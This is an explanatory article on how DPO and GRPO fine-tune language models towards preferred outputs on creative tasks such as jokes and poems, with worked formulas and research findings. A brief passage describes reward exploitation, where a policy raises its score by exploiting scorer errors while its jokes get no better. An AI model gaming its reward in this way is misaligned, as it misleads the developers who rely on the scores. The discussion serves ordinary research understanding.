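# Direct preference optimisation and group-relative policy optimisation on creative tasks

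## Preference training and the problem of scoring creative work

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are methods for fine-tuning a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, towards outputs that people or automated judges prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a language model directly on records of which of two answers people liked better. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO to improve a model's mathematics. Researchers have since applied both methods to jokes, stories and pictures, which have no answer key.

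### A task without an answer key

In a typical task from SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), a competition in computer-generated humour, a system must write a joke about a given news headline. The organisers supply headlines but no labelled examples of good jokes. To rank the systems, they show volunteers two jokes about the same headline and ask which is funnier.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a program to compare each final answer with a reference answer. The program returned 1 if the two were mathematically equivalent, as 1/2 and 2/4 are, and 0 otherwise. Joke writing is a non-verifiable task because a joke has no reference answer to match, but people can still say which of two jokes they prefer. Ajayi and Mitra (2026) argue in *HumorRank* that choosing between two jokes demands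 less of a judge than scoring one on its own, and that these choices vary less between judges than scores do.

### Policies, pairs and scorers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. Researchers call the model being trained the policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs. Training moves probability from some outputs to others. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs, such as jokes that someone has picked as good. SFT gives the model examples to imitate but doesn't show it which outputs are worse. A preference pair adds that information. It consists of two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

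A training run can produce far more jokes than people have time to read, so developers usually use an automatic scorer instead. One kind is a reward model, which developers train on preference pairs to give any output a single score. Another is an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to score outputs or pick the better of two. An LLM judge needs no training data of its own, but Ajayi and Mitra found that some judges favoured jokes from their own model family and others tended to prefer the longer joke.

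The scorer and the training algorithm are separate choices. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same reward model for DPO and GRPO. For DPO, they paired the highest-scoring reply to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, and for GRPO they used the raw scores. When two experiments use different scorers, a gain from the better scorer can easily be mistaken for a gain from the algorithm.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

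A reward model needs a rule that connects its scores with people's choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each output has a hidden quality score r, and that the probability of a reader preferring output A to output B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If joke A has a score of 2 and joke B a score of 1, the probability that a reader prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 per cent. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 per cent, because the formula uses only the difference. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and the scores of two jokes about different headlines do not show which is funnier. Leaderboards often use the same formula on the Elo scale from chess, where a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64 per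 cent chance of winning.

To train a reward model, developers use the formula to find scores that would explain readers' choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reader's choice. If the model scored the chosen joke one point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31; if it scored it one point lower, the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. DPO uses the same formula but needs no separate reward model.

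The formula gives each joke one score for all readers, so it cannot distinguish a mild shared preference from divided tastes, a difference that matters for humour. If 73 per cent of choices favour joke A over joke B, every reader may mildly prefer A, or 73 per cent of readers may always prefer A while the rest always prefer B. The fitted gap between their scores is one point in both cases.

### The objective that both methods share

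DPO and GRPO start from the same goal, which is to find the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The expected reward is the average score of the outputs that the policy writes. Raising it means shifting probability towards outputs that score well. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's distribution departs from that of a reference model. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT, though some recipes update it from time to time. To compute the KL term, one takes outputs from the policy, divides the policy's probability for each by the reference model's probability, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

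Suppose the reference model has ten jokes for a headline and tells each with probability 0.1. The jokes score 0.5 on average, and the best scores 1.0. A policy that always told the best joke would gain 0.5 in expected reward, but its KL term would be the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, which is less than the gain, so the policy does better to switch. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 1.15, so it does better to keep the reference model's probabilities than to switch.

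Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was trained on, so its scores mean little if the policy's outputs become too different. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. However, the penalty can only keep the policy close to the reference model. If that model already told the same few jokes, a strong penalty would make the policy likely to keep repeating them.

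### Offline and online training

In offline training, the policy learns from a fixed set of outputs collected beforehand. In online training, the current policy writes new outputs at every step, a scorer rates them, and the next update uses the ratings. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the range between the two with a number s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the samples. Online training has s = 1 and offline training s = ∞. Their semi-online runs used values of 5, 10 and 100.

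Fixed samples become outdated as the policy changes. An offline pair may train the policy to avoid a pun it stopped making hundreds of updates ago, while a newer bad habit goes uncorrected because no pair contains it. Online training avoids this problem, but the policy must generate text throughout the run and the scorer must evaluate that text as the policy produces it.

Shao and colleagues classed DPO as an offline method and GRPO as an online one, which accurately describes the original recipes. But Lanchantin and colleagues ran DPO offline, semi-online and online, and Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, trained a joke writer offline with a group-relative method, using a fixed pool of 24 jokes per prompt. An experiment that compares offline DPO with online GRPO changes both the algorithm and how recently the samples were generated, so its result cannot show which change made the difference.

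### Quality, diversity and stability

Quality is how good a single output is, often measured by the rate at which judges prefer it to a rival. Diversity is how much a model's outputs for one prompt differ from each other. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, describe a 2023 experiment by Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting, who collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT and found that over 90 per cent of them repeated the same 25. Any of the 25 might amuse a reader who had not heard it before, so a test that showed each reader one joke could miss the repetition. A model that strung random words together would produce outputs that were diverse but poor.

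A stable training run improves steadily and ends in much the same place when repeated. An unstable run might produce varied and funny jokes for 500 steps, then start repeating a stock phrase that the scorer overrates. This is reward exploitation, in which the score rises because of the scorer's errors while the jokes get no better. A developer who saved the model at step 500 could truthfully report good quality and diversity, but readers would not learn about the later collapse.

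### Why a creative reward is hard to specify

People disagree about creative work, they often cannot write down what they like, and the value of a piece depends on what already exists. These problems are separate, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Even experts disagree considerably. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), five expert annotators chose the funnier of two captions for a cartoon. Chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement. Two experts picked at random agreed 77 per cent of the time when the captions ranked 10th and 1,000th, and 68 per cent when they ranked 30th and 300th.

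Some of the disagreement between readers is noise, but some of it follows a pattern. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) models each reader's taste in stories as a set of weights on features of the text, and the readers fall into groups that correlate strongly with expertise. Audiences for jokes differ too. Tikhonov and Ivanov trained a model on Reddit votes that predicted 83 per cent of choices in the Reddit data, but only 52 and 51 per cent for two other audiences, about the level of chance. A model trained on one of those audiences, a group of recruited assessors, still predicted 72 per cent of the Reddit choices, so the audiences share some tastes. A developer who trains on "funniness" is in practice training for a particular audience. According to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), reward models and LLM judges often fit human ratings badly where annotators' tastes diverge on answers of similar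 overall quality.

Even a single judge can have difficulty writing criteria down. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine expert users graded the outputs of a language model and discovered the criteria they needed only by grading. Two of them first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they accepted lists in which most entries were proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. These were extraction tasks, so the result applies to stories and jokes only by analogy.

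Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured the same difficulty in creative fields, but for a group's shared taste rather than one person's. They compared three predictors of which texts people had rewarded with votes, prizes or publication. The first used only checks that a program can run. The second added written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The third learned directly from the texts and their outcomes. They counted whatever the third could predict beyond the second as preference that is hard to put into words. This made up 34 to 39 per cent of shared preference in creative writing and academic peer review.

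Adding criteria improved the predictor, but it still scored lower than one that learned directly from the stories. For votes on stories in one Reddit forum, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the criteria-based predictor's score from 0.607 to 0.665, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Its estimated ceiling was 0.668. The direct predictor scored 0.79, or about 0.74 after correcting for irrelevant cues.

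The result for jokes was different, which surprised the researchers. Written criteria accounted for about 85 per cent of the predictable preference in votes on Reddit's joke forum, although programs could check relatively little of that preference. This suggests that an LLM judge with a good list of criteria could capture most of what one crowd finds funny, so the larger problem is choosing the crowd. A reward built from written criteria would miss more of what makes stories win popular votes.

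Scoring is also difficult because a joke can lose its value while its wording stays the same. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) defines an object's creativity as a function of newness, surprise and value, relative to the set of objects already known in its field. The same object can therefore become less creative as the set grows. The set can be small or large. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) separates novelty relative to the creator's own earlier ideas from novelty relative to all of human history. A scorer that is given only one headline and one joke has access to neither set, so it will rate a repeated pun as highly as the original.

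Researchers dispute how much language models repeat themselves and each other. *Artificial Hivemind* reports strong repetition of both kinds in a study of more than 70 models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are naturally less alike. They still found some excess similarity under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the effect is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse, without further training.

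## How DPO learns from pairs

Before DPO, developers usually trained a reward model on preference pairs, then used reinforcement learning to maximise the shared objective with that model's scores. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single loss on the pairs can replace both stages. They took an equation for the best possible policy, solved it for the reward, and substituted the result into the Bradley–Terry formula.

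### From the objective to the loss

Let x be a prompt, such as a headline, and y a reply. The policy gives the reply probability π(y|x), the reference model gives it π_ref(y|x), and its reward is r(x, y). All logarithms are natural. For one prompt, the objective is to maximise the average, over the policy's replies, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise, the average of

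log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one logarithm, with π(y|x) above the line and π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) below it. The lower part is almost a probability distribution, except that its values over all replies do not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z(x), corrects this and defines a new policy:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

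The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model tells joke A with probability 0.1 and joke B with probability 0.9. A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies A's probability by exp(2), about 7.39, and B's by 1. The products are 0.739 and 0.9, so Z is 1.639, and the best policy tells A with probability 0.45 and B with probability 0.55.

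For a real language model Z(x) is out of reach, because the sum runs over every possible reply. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by rearranging the equation to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example, the first term is 0.75 for A and −0.25 for B, and the second is 0.25 for both, so the terms add up to the rewards of 1 and 0. Both jokes answer the same headline, so Z(x) is the same for both and cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other.

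The last step is to put the trainable policy π in the place of π\* and adjust it until the formula explains the recorded choices, just as one would fit a reward model. For a pair with chosen reply y_w and rejected reply y_l, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The quantity β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward. A reply has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely than it was under the reference model.

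### What each assumption contributes

The KL penalty gives the best policy a simple formula, and some other penalties work too. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) showed that the penalties that lead to a DPO-style loss are those whose best policy gives every reply a nonzero probability.

The reference model must also give every reply a probability above zero, or the ratio is undefined. Language models meet this condition in principle, but a joke that the reference model almost never generates needs a very large reward, or a very small β, before the optimal policy generates it often.

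Z(x) cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. This loses no information about preferences, because adding the same number to the reward of every joke about a headline changes neither the readers' predicted choices nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, among all rewards that differ only in this way, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref). DPO can therefore represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can.

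Real readers may not follow the formula. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and the two-stage method still share the same best policy when readers depart from it, provided that some set of finite scores fits the choices best. But there is then less reason to treat the implicit reward as the readers' true hidden score.

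These results concern the exact optimum. In practice, the pairs cover a tiny fraction of possible replies, and updating the model's parameters for one reply also changes the probabilities of others. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that DPO has no theoretical guarantee of how much lowering the loss will raise the expected reward.

### The gradient and the role of β

Let m be the scaled margin, the quantity inside σ in the loss. Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

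β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is a weight that depends on how well the policy already separates the pair.

In this example, β = 0.1 and the model is partway through training on a pair of jokes. The chosen joke's log-ratio to the reference model is +2, so that joke is about 7 times as likely as before. The rejected joke's log-ratio is −3, so that joke is about a twentieth as likely as before. The gap is 5 and the scaled margin is 0.5. The loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47, and the weight is σ(−0.5), or about 0.38.

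At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.05 at a margin of 3 and rises to 0.95 at a margin of −3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model's text could degenerate.

In the DPO loss, β determines how far apart the two log-ratios must be before a pair's weight in the gradient becomes small. A margin of 3, which is β times the gap between the log-ratios, requires a gap of 30 when β is 0.1 but only 6 when β is 0.5, so a larger β lets the policy stay closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts, while Pipano and colleagues used 0.01 for the same kind of task.

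A very small β leaves little variety. In the earlier two-joke example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the best policy's probability of producing joke A from 0.45 to 0.9996.

### Likelihood displacement

If the log-ratios are instead −4 for the chosen joke and −9 for the rejected one, the gap is still 5, so the margin, loss and weight are the same as before. But the chosen joke now has less than a fiftieth of the probability it had before training. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can be equally low whether the chosen joke has become more likely or both jokes have become much less likely.

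During training, the average log-probability of the chosen replies can fall along with the loss, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other replies become more likely. The displacement is benign if those replies are as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse. In a model trained to write jokes, the probability might shift to a better joke on the same headline or to a bland sentence that readers never compared with another reply.

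Razin and colleagues found that the preferred answer can become less likely even when a small model is trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "Yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

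They found the same effect when they trained a chat model to refuse unsafe requests, a more realistic task. For over 70 per cent of the requests, both replies in the pair were refusals, with one marked as better. DPO lowered the model's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

They argue that displacement happens when the model's internal representations of the two replies are similar, so pushing the rejected reply down also pushes the chosen one down. They measured this similarity with a score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen replies lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict the effect.

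Such similar pairs are common, which *DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes to how developers build preference datasets. The paper also reports displacement on data the model did not train on. Two jokes that one model writes about the same headline may well share a premise, which could make them a risky pair, though these experiments did not use jokes.

Pipano and colleagues give a different explanation, based on the loss itself. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the replies in the dataset. If some reply outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those in it, the best policy for that objective gives every reply in the dataset at most 37 per cent of its reference probability. The dataset has two jokes per headline, so a joke at least as good almost certainly exists outside it.

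It is less clear how much harm displacement does. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the best-performing models were not always those that gave the highest probability to better replies and the lowest to worse ones. Razin and colleagues also think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, since DPO has worked well there. In creative work, a fall in the chosen joke's probability may even be welcome if other good jokes become more likely. The worrying case is what *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls squeezing, where both replies lose probability to outputs the model already strongly favours. A model trained to write jokes would then produce its stock jokes more often.

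### Proposed remedies

One common remedy adds a likelihood term to the loss:

DPO loss − λ log π(y_w|x)

The extra term penalises a low probability for the chosen reply, so it gives the two example pairs different losses. If the reference model gave both chosen jokes the same probability and λ is 0.1, the second pair's loss is now 0.6 higher than the first's. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that such a term prevented the drop in refusals. They got a larger improvement by running ordinary DPO on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar replies. Both remedies have drawbacks for a joke writer, because the likelihood term brings back some of the imitation of SFT and strict filtering discards most of a dataset that may already be small.

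Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to solve a related problem. If every recorded choice favours joke A over joke B, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best when the gap between their scores is infinite. DPO's optimum then gives B a probability of zero, however large β is. Unanimous choices are likely in small samples. If 80 per cent of all readers prefer A, three readers will all choose A about half the time.

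IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared error:

( log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2τ) )²

Here τ plays the role of β. IPO's loss pulls the gap towards a fixed target and penalises overshooting, whereas widening the gap always lowers DPO's loss a little. Suppose the reference model tells two jokes equally often and readers always prefer the first. At DPO's optimum the model tells only the first joke, while at IPO's optimum with τ = 1 it tells that joke 62 per cent of the time. A larger τ brings the figure closer to 50 per cent. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in small simulations with three or four possible actions, but did not test it on language models.

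However, IPO does not prevent displacement. With τ = 0.1 the target gap is 5, so both example pairs have an IPO loss of zero, including the one whose chosen joke has lost almost all its probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes more generally that IPO, like DPO, limits the ratio between the two replies but not how far each moves from the reference model. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO.

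The fixed target also means that IPO can reach zero loss with the pair still in the wrong order if the reference model favours the rejected joke strongly enough, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains. With a target of 5, a rejected joke that began about 400 times as likely as the chosen one would still be 2.7 times as likely at zero loss.

Pipano and colleagues instead changed the penalty that the loss is derived from. Their method, SquaredPO, is DPO with a separate β for each reply, which grows as that reply loses probability. They compared it with DPO by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.63 per cent kept losing probability in every later pass under DPO, against 4.21 per cent under SquaredPO. GPT-4 judged the trained models' outputs against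 the original model's. DPO's win rate fell from 51.8 per cent after one pass to 34.7 per cent after four, while SquaredPO's stayed near 51 per cent, barely better than the original model. After a single pass, DPO did slightly better than SquaredPO on general benchmarks.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the problem extends to a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Suppose a reference model already writes ideal puns but poor satire. They prove, under mild assumptions, that if minimising such a loss improves the satire, it must also move the puns away from the ideal. This happens because a policy identical to the reference model has a margin of zero on every pair, and changing the policy can almost always lower the loss further. Their alternative, EXPO, uses an explicit penalty for departing from the reference model and no implicit reward.

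None of these remedies has solved displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls it a critical issue and links it to pairs with weak or ambiguous preferences.

### What a pair leaves out

A preference pair records which joke won but not by how much. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, note that the original DPO uses only this binary information. They add an offset to the loss, which requires a wider margin when one reply is much better than the other.

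Repeated votes on a pair can provide some information about how strong the preference is. If the dataset keeps 100 votes on a pair and they split 55 to 45, the loss is lowest at a scaled margin of 0.2. If they split 95 to 5, it is lowest at 2.9. A dataset that stores only one verdict per pair loses this information, because it records a near tie and a clear win the same way.

Choosing only some pairs for training can also leave out whole outputs. Eight jokes about one headline form 28 pairs, but the best-against-worst recipe of Lanchantin and colleagues would use only one pair and ignore the six jokes ranked in between. DPO does not require leaving outputs out. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations of each film-review opening and trained on all six pairs. They also derived a version of the loss that uses a full ranking.

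Discarding information can help when judgments are noisy. Judges are more likely to agree about the best and worst of eight jokes than about the fourth and fifth, and the caption experts likewise agreed more often when the ranks were further apart. Ignoring the size of the difference also limits the damage when a scorer greatly overrates one joke, because a win in a pair counts the same however high the joke's score.

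The same simplification causes problems when readers like two jokes about equally. DPO still trains the policy to separate them, and its loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Using only the best and worst of the eight responses also leaves out the comparisons that would show what makes a good joke better than a decent one. If the worst response is not a joke at all, the policy may learn little more than to write something with a punchline.

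### What DPO needs during training

For each pair, DPO needs the log-probabilities of both replies under the policy and under the reference model. It does not need a reward model during training, and the policy does not have to generate any replies. Lanchantin and colleagues add that the loss does not depend on how the replies were produced, so they can come from another model or a person. For the same reason, developers can refresh the pairs during training, as in online and semi-online DPO.

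When the replies come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that wrote them as the reference model. If that model is not available, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen replies and use it instead, so that the reference model has been trained on the kind of text in the pairs.

DPO still needs someone or something to choose the better reply in each pair, often a reward model or an LLM judge. Even in the original DPO paper, a sentiment classifier labelled the film-review pairs. DPO removes the scorer from the training loop, but the labels still reflect the scorer's preferences. If a judge favours long jokes, the chosen jokes will tend to be long, and the policy will learn to write long ones.

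## How GRPO learns from scored groups

At each training step in GRPO, the policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, and the scorer rates each one. The update then makes outputs that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Shao and colleagues developed GRPO by simplifying proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used to train language models against a reward model.

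### Replacing PPO's value network

The simplest way to learn from scores is to raise the log-probability of every sampled output in proportion to its score. But if a policy's poems all score between 0.4 and 0.9, this pushes up the probability of every poem it samples, including the bad ones. Better poems still gain on average, but only after many samples. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual score on that prompt, speeds up learning. Poems that score above the baseline then become more likely, and poems that score below it become less likely. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage.

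PPO takes its baseline from a value network, a second model trained alongside the policy to predict, from the text so far, the reward the finished output will earn. Shao and colleagues dropped the value network because it is usually about as large as the policy, which adds a lot of memory and computation, and because it is hard to train. A reward model usually scores only the finished text, but the value network has to predict that score at every token (a word or piece of a word), even three words into a poem.

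GRPO uses the average score of the group as the baseline. This suits reward models, whose scores are comparable only between outputs for the same prompt. But every token in an output receives the same advantage, so a weak last line also counts against a good first line. For mathematics, Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, but a poem has no obvious equivalent of a correct step.

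### One training step

A step begins with a saved copy of the current policy. This copy, called the old policy, writes a group of G outputs, y₁ to y_G, for each prompt x in the batch. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64. The reward model then gives each output a score, r₁ to r_G.

Next comes the advantage of each output:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero, so the group affects the update only through the KL penalty.

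The update then adjusts the policy to increase

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_it A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_it ]

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in output i. The ratio ρ_it is the current policy's probability for token t of that output, divided by the old policy's probability for it. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a token in an above-average poem stops gaining once it is 20 per cent more likely than when the old policy wrote it. A token in a below-average poem stops losing once it is 20 per cent less likely. This limits how far one batch can move the policy when developers make several updates on it. With only one update per batch, as Shao and colleagues appear to have done, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect.

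The last term, D_it, estimates the KL penalty:

D_it = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

Both probabilities are for the same token. The estimate is zero when the policy and the reference model give the token the same probability, 0.19 when the policy's probability is twice the reference model's, and 0.31 when it is half. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly in the loss, which keeps it out of the advantage calculation. Shao and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.04.

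DeepSeekMath also describes an iterative version of GRPO for long runs, because the reward model may become less suited to the policy's outputs as training continues. This version periodically retrains the reward model on the policy's recent outputs, mixed with 10 per cent older data, and makes the current policy the new reference model. In the paper's main experiment, GRPO raised accuracy on competition mathematics problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

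### Two groups of poems

The following table applies the advantage formula to two groups of four poems, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.187 | 1.60, 0, −0.53, −1.07 |
| 0.61, 0.60, 0.60, 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.007 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

A reader would probably notice a difference between the poems scored 0.9 and 0.4, but might well find the poems scored 0.61 and 0.59 equally good. Yet because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the second two poems get advantages nearly as large as the first two, and the poem scored 0.59 receives a stronger push downwards than the one scored 0.4.

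In every group whose scores are not all equal, the squares of the advantages add up to G, the number of responses in the group. Poems with nearly equal scores therefore get advantages as large overall as poems with very different scores. If the scorer's ratings of a single poem vary by 0.01 from one run to the next, the advantages in a group whose scores differ by about that much are mostly noise.

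### Criticism of the two divisions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the objective should not divide by the standard deviation or by length. Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions.

They call the effect of dividing by the standard deviation a difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Suppose a program scores eight answers to a mathematics problem as 1 or 0. If four are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and every advantage is +1 or −1. If seven are right, it is 0.33, so each right answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. Ignoring signs, the advantages add up to 8 in the evenly split group and 5.3 in the group with seven right answers. Without the division, the totals would be 4 and 1.75. The division therefore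 gives the easier problem more relative weight, but still less than the evenly split one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, concludes that GRPO puts the most emphasis on nearly decided prompts, which is true of the single wrong answer but not of the group as a whole.

A small standard deviation is a worse problem with poems, because it can mean that no poem is noticeably better than another. When answers are marked right or wrong, a right answer always scores a full point more than a wrong one, so a small standard deviation means that few answers differ from the rest.

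Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2 in the first group of poems and 0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01 in the near-equal group. The best poem in the first group is now reinforced 30 times as strongly as the best in the near-equal group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. It also shows that the undivided advantage is the same, up to a constant factor, as that of an older method that compares each output with the average of the others. For example, the poem scored 0.9 beats the average of the other three by 0.4, which is 4/3 of its advantage of 0.3.

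The length criticism concerns the factor 1/|y_i|. Suppose two bad poems, one of 100 tokens and one of 400, both have an advantage of −1. Each token of the short poem gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of the long one gets −0.0025. Long failures therefore lose less probability per token than short ones. Among good outputs, short ones gain more per token. A model trained to write stories could drift towards long, weak ones even if the scores did not depend on length.

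To test Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Under ordinary GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even as the gains in reward slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter on the test problems, with similar accuracy. The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it does not show the effect of each.

Removing the divisions does not always help. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO has smaller biases but noisier gradients. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026), Dr. GRPO averaged 39.0 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.0 for GRPO. Both experiments used right-or-wrong scores, so neither tested near-equal poems.

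Another variant, DAPO, skips groups in which all the scores are equal. This filter would remove many tied groups if a judge gave poems whole-number marks, but it would keep the group scored 0.59 to 0.61. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the three methods as different ways of handling the group's standard deviation. Other variants replace the normalised scores with ranks or softmax weights.

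Experiments described as GRPO may use different formulas. Lanchantin and colleagues do not divide by response length, and they define the advantage as the score minus the group's average. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) divide this difference by the group's standard deviation. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), common software packages have replaced the original averaging with a loss that gives every token in the group equal weight.

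### Groups of two and the link to DPO

With only two outputs, the scores no longer matter beyond their order. Let the scores be a and b, with a the higher. The mean is halfway between them, so the outputs lie (a − b)/2 above and below it. The standard deviation is also (a − b)/2, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. Poems scored 0.9 and 0.4 produce the same advantages as poems scored 0.61 and 0.60. (Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives +0.71 and −0.71, which also depend only on the order.)

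Such a group contains the same information as a preference pair. If y_w is the better output and y_l the worse one, the first update moves the policy's parameters in the direction

½ × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

leaving aside the KL penalty and the length division. The DPO gradient has the same bracket, multiplied by β × σ(−m) instead of ½.

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) builds on this similarity and describes GRPO as a contrastive method, one that learns by separating good examples from bad ones. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, GRPO averages the same bracketed term over every pair of one right and one wrong answer in the group. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO in the same way. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, without clipping, GRPO and DPO then differ only in the positive weights they give each pair.

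Graded scores also allow a pairwise form, in which each pair's weight is proportional to its score gap. In a group of poems scored 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the six pairs have gaps that total 1.6. The pair of best and worst poems accounts for 0.5 of that, or 31 per cent, and the three pairs that include the best poem account for 75 per cent. DPO with best-against-worst pairs would use only the poems scored 0.9 and 0.4.

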